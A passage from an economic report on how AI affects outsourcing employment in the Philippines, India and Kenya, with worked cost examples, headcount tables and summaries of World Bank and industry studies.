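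IBPAP's president, Jack Madrid, blamed the industry's lower targets on AI, slower decisions by investors and competition from countries such as South Africa, Egypt, Poland, Vietnam and Colombia. The downside case also reflects domestic problems, including discouraging policies, a shortage of talent and poor infrastructure, according to BusinessWorld's *AI, global competition force Philippines' IT-BPM industry to cut targets* (2026). Because it combines all these factors, it is a poor guide to how badly the industry could do if AI took over most routine calls.

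Forecasts within the industry vary. At the July briefing, IBPAP put the 2026 workforce at 1.96 million, slightly above the 1.94 million in its published overview. For 2027 it forecast 1.99 million workers and revenue of 45.3 billion dollars. If that workforce forecast proves right, the downside case for 2028 would mean losing about 140,000 jobs in a single year. A month earlier, the contact-centre association had said its own segment was on track for 2.3 million workers by 2028 (Newsbytes.PH, *PH contact center sector grows to 1.68 million workers despite AI expansion*, 2026), which is more than IBPAP's new best case for the entire industry.

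### Why companies still hire Filipino agents

Part of the delay comes from contracts, which often run for several years. A client that switches to AI also has to test it and decide who is responsible for its mistakes. Many outsourcing firms charge by the agent hour, so they lose revenue if they automate their own work before a client demands it.

Low wages also slow the replacement of agents by AI. Philippine call-centre workers earn about 243 to 1,948 dollars a month, while the American average is about 2,866, according to figures that Rogelberg cites. Clients pay Philippine firms more than the agent's wage, but contact-centre revenue per worker is still only 20,100 dollars a year, or 1,675 a month. If an agent in either country resolves 800 contacts a month, each contact costs the client about 2.10 dollars in the Philippines and 3.60 in the United States, counting only the American's wage.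 An AI system priced at 3 dollars per contact would replace the American agent first, while one priced at 1 dollar would be cheaper than both agents.

Companies are also still moving work to the Philippines. The country had 17 percent of the world's outsourcing workforce in 2025, up from 15 percent in 2022. If its share had stayed at 15 percent, it would have gained only about 100,000 of the 320,000 jobs it added. This is a loose estimate because the shares are rounded, but it suggests that much of the growth came from a larger share of a slowly growing world market. In July 2026 the Canadian outsourcing firm NQX announced it would invest 632 million pesos and create 725 jobs outside Metro Manila, according to Newsbytes.PH's *Canadian BPO firm plans P632-M expansion in PH, eyes new provincial sites* (2026).

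The most optimistic explanation comes from Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment company Apollo. He argues that companies buy more customer service as AI makes it cheaper, just as more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. Economists call this the Jevons paradox. At a lower cost per contact, companies can serve more customers and open more channels.

Slok cites yearly growth in Philippine outsourcing employment and a fall in unemployment from 9 percent in 2021 to about 5 percent in July 2026. Rogelberg reports that call-centre employment nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, but IBPAP's figures show a rise of 64 percent for the whole industry. One would also expect employment to rise if contracts and low wages were only delaying job losses. The unemployment rate is even weaker evidence, because 2021 was a pandemic year and the industry employs only about 4 percent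 of Filipino workers. If the industry dismissed 100,000 people and none found work, national unemployment would rise by only about 0.2 percentage points.

### How many more contacts would be needed

Slok does not give the number of contacts, which is the figure his argument needs. Suppose AI resolves 40 percent of a call centre's contacts without a person. Out of every 100 contacts, 60 still reach an agent. To give agents 100 contacts again, the total has to rise to 100 ÷ 0.6, or about 167, an increase of 67 percent. If AI resolves a share s of contacts, the increase needed is

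s / (1 − s).

To keep the number of contacts handled by people unchanged, total contacts would have to grow by 25 percent if AI resolves a fifth of them, 150 percent if it resolves three fifths and 400 percent if it resolves four fifths.

This formula assumes every contact takes the same amount of work, but AI usually handles the easy ones. In an invented example, a centre receives 1,000 calls, of which 400 are simple and take 4 minutes each and 600 are complicated and take 10. Agents spend 7,600 minutes on them. If AI resolves all the simple calls, it handles 40 percent of the calls but only 21 percent of the work, leaving agents with 6,000 minutes. Contacts then need to rise by only 27 percent to restore the agents' original workload.

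AI can also help agents with the calls they still handle, which further reduces the hours of work. The table also includes the effect of an assistant that lets agents resolve 15 percent more contacts an hour.

| What AI does | Agent hours left if contacts don't rise | Rise in contacts needed to keep hours constant |
|---|---|---|
| Resolves 40% of contacts, all equally long | 60% | 67% |
| Resolves the 40% that are short | 79% | 27% |
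| Resolves 40%, all equally long, and speeds up agents by 15% | 52% | 92% |
| Resolves the 40% that are short and speeds up agents by 15% | 69% | 46% |

Whether contacts rise this much depends on the price elasticity of demand, as it did for the fan maker with Mexican workers. Suppose a contact costs 2 dollars when an agent handles it and 40 cents when AI does. If AI resolves 40 percent of contacts, the average cost falls to 1.36 dollars. Contacts then rise by 67 percent only if the elasticity is about 1.3.

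Demand for customer service may not grow much as it gets cheaper. People contact their bank because a payment has gone wrong, and cheaper service doesn't make that happen more often. But companies have long made themselves hard to reach to save money, and cheap AI lets them offer service at night, in more languages and to customers who would once have given up on hold. Some of these new contacts would end with a human agent, but probably a smaller share than of existing contacts, because many would be simple questions that people didn't bother to ask before.

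If the world's outsourcing workforce shrank by 10 percent, the Philippines could keep its present number of workers by continuing to take jobs from other countries, raising its share of the workforce from 17 to about 19 percent. It could not do this for long if AI kept improving.

### Agents who use AI

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) found that an AI assistant raised productivity at a large call centre by 15 percent, with the largest gains among beginners. The assistant used a language model from before ChatGPT and suggested replies, which human agents could use or ignore. Current systems can hold the conversation themselves and make changes to the customer's account, so the 15 percent figure probably understates how much AI can help an agent now.

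The study measured productivity, not employment. An agent who resolves 15 percent more issues an hour needs 13 percent fewer hours for the same work. If that applied to all 1.68 million people in Philippine contact centres and contacts did not increase, about 220,000 fewer workers would be needed, even though the AI never resolved a contact alone.

The gain AI gives beginners could help or hurt the Philippines. It makes new recruits useful sooner, which lowers training costs. But it also makes it easier for companies to open a centre in Egypt or Colombia, where agents have less experience, and experience is one of the things clients pay the Philippines for.

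Employers' data are more recent but cover other countries. Punongbayan cites a June 2026 assessment by Yale's Budget Lab, which found no clear relationship between AI use and changes in American employment. He also cites an August study from Stanford, based on American payrolls through June, which found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had lagged in AI-exposed occupations compared with less exposed ones. Weaker hiring explained most of the gap. The researchers call the results descriptive, so the study does not prove that AI caused the gap.

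### A delayed decline or a lasting adaptation

The Philippine figures may mean that the industry is adapting. *Salesforce says AI will reshape PH BPO jobs* (Calimag, 2026) reports that the American software company Salesforce expects AI to take over repetitive work while employees move to more complex and valuable tasks. Madrid says that members whose AI trials affected entry-level jobs were able to move the employees in those jobs to other work. He said in September that the strategy had shifted from adding workers to building skills, according to Newsbytes.PH's *IT-BPM roadmap puts AI skills, higher-value services at center of 2028 push* (2026).

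IT services earn the Philippines 33,300 dollars per worker a year, compared with 20,100 in contact centres. At those rates, moving 100,000 agents into IT work would add about 1.3 billion dollars a year, or 3 percent of the industry's revenue. But IT services employ only 190,000 people, and programming is also highly exposed to AI. The country would also have to compete with India for the work.

Another argument for adaptation is that customers prefer dealing with people. SunStar's *AI, US policy shifts test resilience of PH outsourcing* reports the industry view that empathy is a Filipino strength and that many customers trust a person more because AI sometimes makes things up. This probably holds for a disputed hospital bill, but it is less persuasive for a password reset, and AI's mistakes are becoming rarer.

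Alternatively, the decline may have barely started. Madrid himself said of AI in July that "we have not really seen it scale yet". If he is right, the industry's growth so far is weak evidence of how it will cope when AI does scale. Salesforce, which sells AI systems for customer service, cut 4,000 of its own customer service roles in 2025, and its chief executive said he needed fewer people.

In November 2026 Guanzon reported accounts from workers and their organisations that differ from IBPAP's. John Kyle Enero, a vice president of the call-centre workers' group BIEN Pilipinas, said that AI had already displaced workers in both voice and written support. He described AI projects that put staff on "floating status", in which a company keeps them on its payroll without work or pay. They may still appear in the industry's headcount, which would make its growth look stronger than it is.

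Enero also said that AI systems now grade agents' calls on rigid pass-or-fail rules, which adds pressure and could reduce their bonuses. He said training has brought higher targets but not higher pay. Aquino is glad to have the tools, but he fears many workers will lose their jobs if companies keep automating human tasks.

BIEN Pilipinas and IBPAP both have reasons to be selective with their evidence, and neither has published figures for how many people AI has displaced. Both accounts can be true, since one company may redeploy its staff while another stops paying them.

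Entry-level hiring would be a better guide than either account, but IBPAP's yearly totals don't show it. Slower growth does not necessarily mean many fewer openings, because call centres constantly replace people who leave. Assuming a quarter of the workforce leaves each year, companies would have hired about 545,000 people in 2024 and 525,000 in 2025. Openings would have fallen by only 4 percent while the number of added jobs fell by more than 40 percent, so first-time job seekers might not have noticed the slowdown.

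New agents usually learn on simple calls, which AI takes over first. Punongbayan warns that the industry could end up demanding experienced workers while weakening its ability to train them, and he recommends paid apprenticeships.

If the industry is adapting, revenue per worker should rise faster than prices as agents move to better-paid work. If its decline is only delayed, entry-level hiring should fall first, and total employment should fall later as clients renew with smaller contracts. So far revenue per worker has risen more slowly than prices, which is evidence against the claim that the industry is already moving to more valuable work.

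### American measures against offshore call centres

American politicians have also tried to bring call-centre jobs home. In July 2025 Senators Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, and Jim Justice, a Republican, introduced the *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025*. It would require employers with at least 50 call-centre workers to notify the government 120 days before moving 30 percent or more of a centre's work abroad. Employers that moved the work would go on a public list for up to five years. While listed, they could not receive federal grants or guaranteed loans, with a few exceptions.

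The bill would also require companies to tell customers at the start of a call if they were talking to AI or to someone abroad, and to transfer them to a person in the United States if they asked. But the public list and the loss of grants would apply only to companies that moved work overseas, so a company that closed an American call centre and used AI instead would keep its grants.

Congress has not passed the bill. A union official was still urging support for it in October 2026, in America's Work Force Union Podcast's *CWA on Call Centers and Ohio AFL-CIO on Election Prep*. If the bill does not pass before the present Congress ends in early January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced. According to the podcast, Texas, Louisiana and New York have passed similar laws, and Michigan is considering two bills.

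The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone, cable and satellite companies, voted on 26 March 2026 to consider rules of its own. The FCC (2026) argued that offshoring had taken jobs from American communities, frustrated customers and helped criminals who make fraudulent calls. Its proposal would

- limit the share of customer calls that a company handles abroad, possibly to 30 percent;
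- require agents abroad to be proficient in American English;
- make companies say where an agent is and transfer customers to the United States on request;
- keep calls that involve passwords, bank details or social security numbers inside the country.

The FCC's *Improving Customer Service and Protecting Consumers Through Onshoring* (2026) leaves much undecided, including the limit itself, which calls would count towards it and how long companies would have to comply. Public comments closed in June. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued that the law the FCC relies on is "not a roving mandate to overhaul call-center operations", so a final rule would probably face a court challenge. Targeted News Service reported that Gallego and Justice sent the FCC a letter on 25 September applauding the proposal. The FCC has not issued a final rule.

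The FCC's rules would directly affect only a small part of the Philippine industry. Telecoms, media and technology clients provide 14 to 18 percent of its business. If North Americans make up the same share of these clients as of all clients, the rules could affect at most about 9 to 13 percent of the industry. The true share is lower because many of these clients are not phone or cable companies. Gallego and Justice's bill would affect much more of the industry.

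The measures are only proposals, but they already make it harder to tell how AI is affecting Philippine jobs. Punongbayan suggests that clients may postpone expansion in the Philippines before any rule takes effect. If an American phone company handled 600 of every 1,000 calls in Manila and 400 at home, a 30 percent limit would force it to move 300 calls out of Manila. It could hire Americans to answer them, or use AI and hire nobody. Manila would lose half its calls either way, so its job figures would look the same.

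In the second case, the limit and AI both cause the loss. Without the limit, the company might have kept the Filipino agents because they cost less. Without AI, it would have had to pay American wages and might have fought the rule harder. A measure meant to create American jobs could speed up automation instead.

The slowdown in hiring began in 2025, before the FCC acted, and the Senate bill appeared only in the second half of that year. American proposals can therefore explain little of the 2025 slowdown, although they may explain more of 2026's. The American measures do not apply to clients in Europe and Asia, who provide about a third of the industry's business. If work for them slowed as much as work for American clients, AI or competition from other countries would be the more likely cause.

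### Who else depends on the industry

Agents receive only part of what their clients pay. An agent earning 30,000 pesos a month makes about 5,800 dollars a year, while the average contact-centre worker brings in 20,100 dollars in revenue. The difference pays for managers, office space, electricity, equipment, taxes and profit. If 100,000 such jobs disappeared, the Philippines would lose about 2 billion dollars of export revenue a year, including about 580 million in agents' pay. Some of the rest already leaves the country as profit for foreign owners or payments for foreign software, so the loss to national income would be less than 2 billion.

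Managers can be among the first to lose their jobs. Mae Caluya, a senior director at a Manila call centre, lost an earlier job in 2024 when her employer decided her management post was redundant. According to TechPilipinas, she told The Straits Times that companies cutting costs start with better-paid staff like her. When AI shrinks a team, fewer supervisors are needed, so managers can lose their jobs even if AI can't do their work.

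Landlords have built much of their business around the industry. AMRO reports that 71 percent of the country's 427 special economic zones were IT parks and centres in 2024. An owner cannot easily convert a building designed for hundreds of night-shift agents, particularly if other tenants are leaving at the same time. Banks that lent money for the building would share any loss.

The provinces have fewer alternatives to this work than Manila does. Expansion outside Manila, like NQX's, brings salaries to cities with few other large office employers, and much of that money goes to local restaurants, drivers and landlords. When a centre there closes, its agents can look for other work locally, move to Manila or compete for remote jobs that are also exposed to AI.

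The people affected include students, many of whom work in call centres while they study, according to a June 2026 article in the student newspaper Atenews. A student who can't get such a job may have to leave university or have a relative pay the fees, and neither outcome would appear in a count of jobs lost to AI.

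## Software and IT services in India

India's outsourcing companies earn more from software work than from call centres. The country's technology sector earned an estimated 315 billion dollars in the year to March 2026, including 246 billion from exports, according to a release from the trade body Nasscom, *India's tech industry continues to redefine AI-led transformation, efficiency and skilling* (2026). IT services, which means building, running and repairing other companies' software, brought in 149 billion, and engineering research and product design brought in 63 billion. Call centres and back offices earned 59 billion, more than the same industry earned in the Philippines.

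### Selling engineers' hours

Suppose a Dutch insurer hires an Indian firm to change the software that handles its claims. The firm assigns engineers in Bengaluru and bills the insurer for every hour they work. The hourly rate is much lower than the insurer would pay in Amsterdam, but much higher than what the firm pays its engineers. Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), India's largest IT services firm, kept 24 percent of its revenue as operating profit in July to September 2026, and Infosys kept 21 percent (Dhruvaraj, 2026, *India's IT firms hold margins as AI gains offset cost pressures*).

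A firm that charges by the hour has to sell more hours to grow, so it must keep hiring. Indian firms arranged their staff in a pyramid, with many new graduates doing routine coding and testing under a few experienced engineers. Graduates can need nine months of training before clients will pay for their work, according to Policy Circle's *IT hiring slowdown signals structural reset*, so firms recruited thousands each year ahead of demand.

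AI reduces the hours a project takes. The World Bank's *AI's Economic Impact* (2026) lists a randomised trial in which programmers with a coding assistant took 56 percent less time per task. The Week, an Indian magazine, reports that AI can halve delivery time in some services, although engineers still have to work out what the client needs, connect the new code to old systems and test it.

### One contract before and after AI

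In this invented example, a project takes 100,000 hours a year, or 50 engineers working 2,000 hours each. The firm charges 30 dollars an hour and spends 23 on pay, offices and training. AI then cuts the hours by 30 percent, so 35 engineers can do the work. The AI tools cost 2 dollars for each remaining hour.

| | Engineers | Client pays | Firm's costs | Firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI, billed by the hour | 50 | $3.00m | $2.30m | $0.70m |
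| With AI, same hourly rate | 35 | $2.10m | $1.75m | $0.35m |
| With AI, old price for the finished work | 35 | $3.00m | $1.75m | $1.25m |
| With AI, new price at renewal | 35 | $2.30m | $1.75m | $0.55m |

Under hourly billing, working faster halves the firm's profit, so the firm has little reason to use AI. If the client pays a fixed price for the finished work, the firm keeps the entire saving until the contract ends or a rival offers to do the job for less. In the last row, the client pays 700,000 dollars less while the firm's costs fall by only 550,000, so the client gets more than the whole saving. The firm's total profit falls, but it is still 24 percent of revenue.

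Before AI, India received the full 3 million dollars, assuming the firm spent all its money at home. After the renewal, India receives 2.16 million, because the client pays 700,000 less and the firm pays 140,000 to a foreign AI company. The firm could move the 15 spare engineers to new projects, but it would need 43 percent more work of this kind to keep all 50 busy.

Clients have started asking for such price cuts. Biswajit Maity, an analyst at the research company Gartner, told The Week that clients increasingly judge a contract's price by how much of the work AI could automate. They are renegotiating sooner and choosing short trials over large, long-term deals. Dev Chandrasekhar of the advisory firm Transcendum told the magazine that suppliers were still keeping the productivity gains, but that this would change as contracts came up for renewal. The steady margins at TCS and Infosys don't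 show whether this has happened, because in the example the margin is about the same before AI as it is after the client has taken its share.

Ashok Soota, chairman of the smaller IT company Happiest Minds, disagrees that prices are under pressure. He says his company passes on its savings and that customers respond by ordering more.

### Counting the staff

The combined workforce of the five largest firms (TCS, Infosys, HCLTech, Wipro and Tech Mahindra) fell by 6,981 in the year to March 2026, after growing by more than 12,700 the year before, according to Policy Circle. TCS, which had announced a restructuring in mid-2025, accounts for the whole fall. The table combines that total with company figures from Entrepreneur India's *From TCS to TechM, Headcount Declines Echo Vembu's IT Hiring Concerns* (2026) and two later reports.

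| | Staff, March 2026 | Change in the year to March 2026 | Change, April to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCS | 584,519 | −23,460 | +13,537 |
| The other four | 945,554 | +16,479 | +2,518 |
| All five | 1,530,073 | −6,981 | +16,055 |

Even the growth at the other four overstates their hiring, because Wipro gained some of its staff by buying companies.

Nasscom's estimates for the whole sector look healthier, with the workforce growing by 2.3 percent in the same year and revenue by 6.1 percent. The sector added 135,000 jobs, up from 133,000 the year before, bringing its workforce to 5.95 million, according to The Pioneer's *India FY26 tech revenues grow 6.1%, says Nasscom*.

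Both sets of figures can be right, because the five firms employ only about a quarter as many people as the whole sector. If they lost 7,000 staff while the sector gained 135,000, the other firms added about 142,000, an increase of 3.3 percent. These figures are approximate, since the five firms' totals include staff outside India and Nasscom published its estimate in February, before the year had ended. Deccan Chronicle's *India's Tech Sector To Expand 6% To $315 Billion in Fiscal 2026* reported that Nasscom also raised its revenue figure for the previous year from 283 to 297 billion dollars. That 14 billion dollar revision is more than three-quarters of the 18 billion dollars of growth Nasscom estimated for fiscal 2026.

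Hiring at the big firms has since recovered. They added 16,055 people between April and September 2026, though experts still saw weak demand, according to Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026). TCS accounts for 84 percent of the increase but still has about 10,000 fewer staff than in March 2025.

### Revenue lost to AI

Sales are growing slowly. In July to September 2026, revenue rose from the previous quarter by 2.3 percent at HCLTech, 1.2 percent at Infosys and 0.5 percent at TCS, and was flat at Wipro, according to EconoTimes' *HCLTech Leads Four Major Indian IT Firms in Q2 Revenue Growth* (2026). These figures exclude the effect of exchange-rate changes. Growth can look much better in rupees, because a weaker rupee makes the same dollar sale worth more. TCS's revenue, for example, rose 1.3 percent in rupees that quarter.

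Acquisitions also add to revenue totals. BNP Paribas expects revenue excluding acquisitions to be lower than last year's, and companies now expect a recovery only in the year starting in April 2027, according to IANS's *IT Q2 results beat low expectations, but demand recovery pushed to FY28* (2026).

HCLTech estimates that AI is cutting revenue from its traditional services by 2 to 3 percent a year. The Indian stockbroker ICICI Direct expects the same rate of decline across traditional IT services for the next couple of years, as PTI reported in *Indian IT faces AI reset* (2026). Infosys says that AI is starting to replace some of its older business but that new AI work makes up for the loss. Tech Mahindra's managers deny that AI is lowering revenue. All three IT companies want investors to believe that they will benefit from AI, so HCLTech's estimate is more persuasive than the other two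 companies' reassurances.

If the whole sector lost 2 to 3 percent of its revenue from IT services, call centres and back offices, it would lose 4 to 6 billion dollars a year, much less than the 18 billion it added last year.

The latest results from TCS imply a faster decline. Its annualized AI revenue rose from 2.6 billion dollars in the June quarter to 3.1 billion in the September quarter. Its total revenue is about 30 billion dollars a year, so the growth in AI work alone would have raised it by about 1.7 percent. Total revenue rose by only 0.5 percent, so revenue from everything else fell by about 1.3 percent in three months, or roughly 5 percent a year. The true decline is probably smaller, because TCS may now count some older projects as AI work. EconoTimes warns that firms define AI revenue differently.

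### Fewer places for graduates

TCS plans to hire 25,000 new graduates in the year to March 2027, down from about 40,000 annually earlier in its expansion. Infosys has kept its target at 20,000. Tech Mahindra's chief executive, Mohit Joshi, expects campus recruitment to resume as revenue becomes easier to predict, but he has given no figure.

TCS could shrink quickly without dismissing anyone. IANS's *TCS Q2 net profit jumps 4 pc to Rs 13,884 crore* (2026) reports that about 13.3 percent of the company's IT services staff left in the year to September. At that rate, about 80,000 people leave each year, and 25,000 graduates would replace fewer than a third of them. The rest of its recruits must come from other employers, and TCS can cut that hiring as soon as orders fall. Policy Circle notes that firms with uncertain demand prefer experienced people who can start on a project at once.

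As in the American factory towns, much of the loss would then fall on young people who never get a first job. Some of the harm may appear only years later, when there are too few experienced engineers to supervise the work that AI cannot do.

### Global capability centres

Some of the work that TCS and its rivals lose stays in India, because their clients open offices there and hire engineers directly. Nasscom lists these offices, known as global capability centres, and engineering research as the sector's main sources of growth. Nasscom's workforce total includes the centres' staff, which helps explain how the sector can grow while its largest firms shrink. NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, argues in *India's Technology Services* (2026) that American multinationals are moving India from competing on low cost to providing more valuable services.

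India gains less when a multinational does the work in its own Indian centre instead of hiring an Indian firm. In the earlier example, an Indian firm made 700,000 dollars of profit on a 3-million-dollar project. If the client hires the same 50 engineers for its own centre, India keeps their pay and the office rent, but most of that profit goes to the client abroad. India can still tax part of the centre's income, and foreign shareholders already own part of the Indian firms, so the loss to national income is less than 700,000 dollars.

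A company with its own centre also has a stronger reason to adopt AI than an outsourcing firm does. It does not lose revenue when its engineers work fewer hours, and it gets the savings without waiting for a contract to expire. India may still gain if the centre hires people for more valuable work, but working for such a centre does not in itself make a job safer from AI.

### The World Bank's study of job advertisements

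Evidence on hiring across all these employers comes from the World Bank's *South Asia Economic Update* (2026). Its researchers examined about 25 million online job advertisements from 437,300 firms between 2020 and 2025, most of them in India. They scored each firm's exposure to AI from the jobs it had advertised before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, then compared how hiring changed afterwards at more and less exposed firms. In simplified form, they estimated

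ln(advertisements) = firm effect + month effect + β × (exposure × after ChatGPT).

The firm effect removes lasting differences between employers, and the month effect removes anything that affects all of them at once. The number β then measures the extra change in hiring at exposed firms.

After ChatGPT's release, job advertisements by a firm at the 75th percentile of AI exposure fell by 1.5 percent relative to those by a firm at the 25th percentile. The gap was 3.2 percent among affiliates of foreign multinationals, 1.5 percent among firms that supply foreign customers and 1.1 percent among purely local firms. *AI's Economic Impact*, a chapter of the World Development Report 2026, puts the average gap at 1.6 percent. The larger gap among affiliates is consistent with the growth of global capability centres, because it compares more exposed affiliates with less exposed ones, and both groups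 could have been growing.

The World Bank uses its average estimate to calculate that about 200,000 job openings were lost by March 2025, or 1.5 percent of the 13 million it counted. This calculation covers all the openings, but the Bank says it assumes that AI affected only the most exposed quarter of firms, which posted about 11 percent of them. Applying the same 1.5 percent to only those firms' openings would put the loss closer to 21,000.

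The fall is much larger for some occupations. In an earlier study, the *South Asia Development Update* (2025), the World Bank estimated that generative AI had reduced monthly listings for the most exposed white-collar jobs that it can readily replace by about 20 percent relative to less exposed jobs. Listings for the most exposed occupations still grew by 41 percent, but those for the least exposed grew by 96 percent, leaving listings for the most exposed about 28 percent lower than if they had kept pace.

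Job listings can fall slightly at the average firm but sharply in some occupations because employers change whom they hire. Firms with more staff exposed to AI shifted their advertisements towards jobs that AI is less able to replace. Listings for entry-level jobs as exposed as a software developer's grew 21 percent more slowly than those for jobs as exposed as an electrician's, while senior roles showed no change. Jobs that required only a school education also lost ground, while demand for people with degrees held up. This is somewhat reassuring for India's engineering graduates, but less so for those looking for a first job.

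The most direct evidence that customers' exposure to AI can reduce hiring by their suppliers abroad comes from 1,824 South Asian suppliers with identifiable foreign customers. Suppliers at the 75th percentile of customer exposure posted 10 percent fewer job advertisements than those at the 25th. The fall was 12 percent among suppliers whose own staff did work that AI could easily replace, and there was no clear effect among the rest. Suppliers with more exposed customers did not adopt AI any faster themselves, so the researchers conclude that the customers were buying less.

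AI may not be the only reason those customers bought less. The companies most exposed to AI include banks and software companies, many of which were cutting costs in late 2022 and 2023 after the pandemic boom. The study's control for month cannot account for a slump that hit them harder than other customers. The study also found no significant difference between suppliers of services and suppliers of manufactured goods, which is surprising if the cause is AI that writes code and answers calls.

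Newer evidence is more encouraging. Since ChatGPT's release, South Asian suppliers have gained American customers faster when both supplier and customer work in sectors exposed to AI, according to the World Bank's *South Asia Economic Update, October 2026* (2026). The study counts business relationships, so a supplier that replaced one large contract with three small ones would look better off even if it needed fewer engineers. Analysts' accounts of shorter and smaller deals suggest this may be happening.

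### Weak demand and American policy

Growth in India's technology services began to slow before AI could do much of the industry's work. According to NITI Aayog, annual growth fell from 11–13 percent during the pandemic to 7–8 percent between 2022 and 2024. Companies had rushed to move their systems online and then had less left to buy. Weak demand probably explains much of the slowdown, because the AI tools of 2023 could rarely complete a project.

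The weakness since then is harder to attribute. Clients in America and Europe have cut optional technology projects, and the war in the Middle East has delayed decisions. Business Standard's *India's IT companies likely to see sombre H1 FY27 as weakness persists* (2026) blames the economy, geopolitics and AI-led pricing pressure. These causes reinforce each other, since a client with poor sales will push harder for the savings from AI.

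Two facts suggest that weak demand is only part of the explanation. NITI Aayog found that specialist providers of AI, cloud and data services were growing strongly while growth at the large Indian firms had slowed to between 3 and 5 percent. Companies are also spending more on technology overall. The Week reported a Gartner forecast that worldwide IT spending will rise from 5.6 trillion dollars in 2025 to 6.3 trillion in 2026, with much of the increase going to AI infrastructure and software. Indian firms could therefore be losing business both because AI is replacing engineers and because clients are spending more of their budgets on AI. That spending would go to the chipmakers and cloud companies that already gain most from AI.

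TCS signed contracts worth $9.6 billion in July to September 2026, but its revenue barely grew. Chandrasekhar thinks AI is why larger order books now produce less revenue growth, because clients pay less for the same work than they did a year ago. But contract values cover several years and can include renewals of existing work, so weak demand for new projects could produce the same pattern.

American policy is a serious risk because almost 60 percent of the sector's exports go to the United States. Tariffs hurt Indian IT firms indirectly by reducing the profits of the American retailers and manufacturers that hire them. Higher costs for H-1B visas, which let foreign specialists work in the United States, make it harder to station engineers at a client's office. These costs also encourage clients to have more of the work done in India, so they could raise or lower Indian employment. The American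 proposals against offshore call centres do not cover software work.

### What the exports pay for

India needs foreign currency to buy oil, and the war in the Middle East has made oil more expensive. If the country lost a tenth of its technology exports, it would earn about 25 billion dollars less a year. It would have to export more of something else, borrow, or import less.

The rupee would probably fall too, as the peso might if the Philippines lost export income. IT firms would gain because they earn dollars and pay most of their staff in rupees, but farmers would pay more for diesel.

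The sector's revenue equals about 7 percent of India's GDP, but it employs only about 1 percent of the country's workers. A similar imbalance exists across South Asia, where jobs exposed to AI are 22 percent of all jobs but pay 42 percent of all wages, according to the World Bank's *Is AI adoption impacting job markets in South Asia?*. IT salaries support landlords, builders, restaurants and private schools in a few Indian cities. Bengaluru and Hyderabad have the highest shares of job listings that require AI skills, followed by Pune and Chennai, so AI jobs are appearing in much the same cities as existing IT jobs.

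Geography may therefore matter less in India than it did in the American towns that lost their factories, where new jobs went mostly to other people. An engineer in Bengaluru whose routine work disappears can look for AI work without moving. But about 280 million people in South Asia will reach working age over the next decade, and a sector that adds 135,000 jobs a year could not have employed most of them even without AI. If those jobs disappeared, India would lose one of its few routes from a degree to a secure, well-paid job. Even if India as a whole gains from AI, cheaper services for everyone else would not replace that route.

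### Past resilience and newer AI

Most of the evidence of resilience predates the most capable AI agents. The World Bank's data on job advertisements end in March 2025, and Nasscom's latest growth figures cover the year to March 2026. The *Remote Labor Index*, introduced by Mazeika and colleagues in October 2025, gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do and measures how often the agent's work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, while two other leading models scored about 21 percent.

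This does not mean AI can now do 41 percent of what Indian firms sell. A freelance project has a clear brief and a finished product, while an IT contract often involves years of maintaining a client's old, poorly documented systems. The index also leaves out the work of checking which results are good.

An invented example shows why that cost matters. A client can pay a person to do a project, or pay 80 dollars for an agent to try it and for someone to check the result. If the agent fails, the client still has to pay the person. With a success rate p and a person's price h, the average cost of trying the agent first is

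80 + (1 − p) × h,

which is below h only if p is greater than 80/h.

| Agent's success rate | Average cost if a person charges $600 | Average cost if a person charges $200 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $665 | $275 |
| 21% | $554 | $238 |
| 41.3% | $432 | $197 |

At a success rate of 2.5 percent, trying the agent first wastes money whether the alternative is a 600-dollar or a 200-dollar worker. At 21 percent, it saves money only against the 600-dollar worker, and at 41.3 percent it also saves a little against the 200-dollar worker. Low wages can protect Indian engineers for several years and then stop protecting them within months, so steady hiring to date is weak evidence of what will happen once agents pass that point. Long contracts and the work of connecting AI to clients' systems would still spread the losses over time.

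Indian firms could also charge clients for checking the work of AI agents. Infosys says its engineers are moving from writing code to supervising systems and validating results. Suppose an Indian engineer checks each project for 20 dollars, running the agent costs another 20 dollars, and Indian engineers redo each failed project for 200 dollars. At the 41.3 percent success rate, the client pays an average of 157 dollars per project instead of 200, and India's engineers receive 137 dollars of that. They would need about 46 percent more projects to earn as much as before.

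## Kenya and other countries hoping to grow through service exports

India and the Philippines built their outsourcing industries before AI could do much of the work. Kenya, Egypt, Jordan, Morocco and Uganda are still building theirs. They have fewer outsourcing jobs to lose, but AI could take over the work they were counting on before companies hire anyone there to do it.

### Services instead of factories

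Most rich countries moved many workers from farms into factories as they grew. A clothing factory can employ people with little schooling, and by exporting it can grow far beyond what a poor home market would buy. UN Trade and Development (UNCTAD) now advises countries like Kenya to turn to services instead, as Kajilwa (2026) reported in *Why services sector offers best bet for jobs, economic development*. UNCTAD argues that China and India are too strong in manufacturing and that robots have made factories depend more on capital, which poor countries lack. Small firms can enter digital services more easily than manufacturing.

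Services provided 72 percent of Kenya's growth between 2006 and 2013 while manufacturing stagnated, according to a World Bank study summarised by tralac, a trade research centre. Economists call this premature deindustrialization, meaning that manufacturing loses ground while a country is still poor. *Services-Led Structural Transformation in East Africa*, by Hamilton, Mensah and Sennoga, finds the same pattern across the region since 1990.

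The World Bank's *Kenya Country Economic Memorandum* (2023) bases its case for services on knowledge-intensive work in IT, finance and the professions, which employs 2 percent of Kenya's workers but produces 14 percent of its GDP and contributed 19 percent of its growth from 2006 to 2019. The average worker in these services therefore produces about eight times as much as the average worker elsewhere. Many of these workers serve Kenyan customers, so the figures are a poor measure of exports.

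The same figures also support the doubters, because even if Kenya doubled employment in these services, 96 percent of its workers would still work elsewhere. The Harvard economist Dani Rodrik, whose method Hamilton and colleagues use, has long argued that the most productive services need educated workers, while most people leaving farms have little schooling. ODI's *The Role of Services in Economic Transformation* found that Kenya's service exports were buoyant but had too few links to the rest of its economy. It also warned that a boom in services could cause Dutch disease by pushing up the currency.

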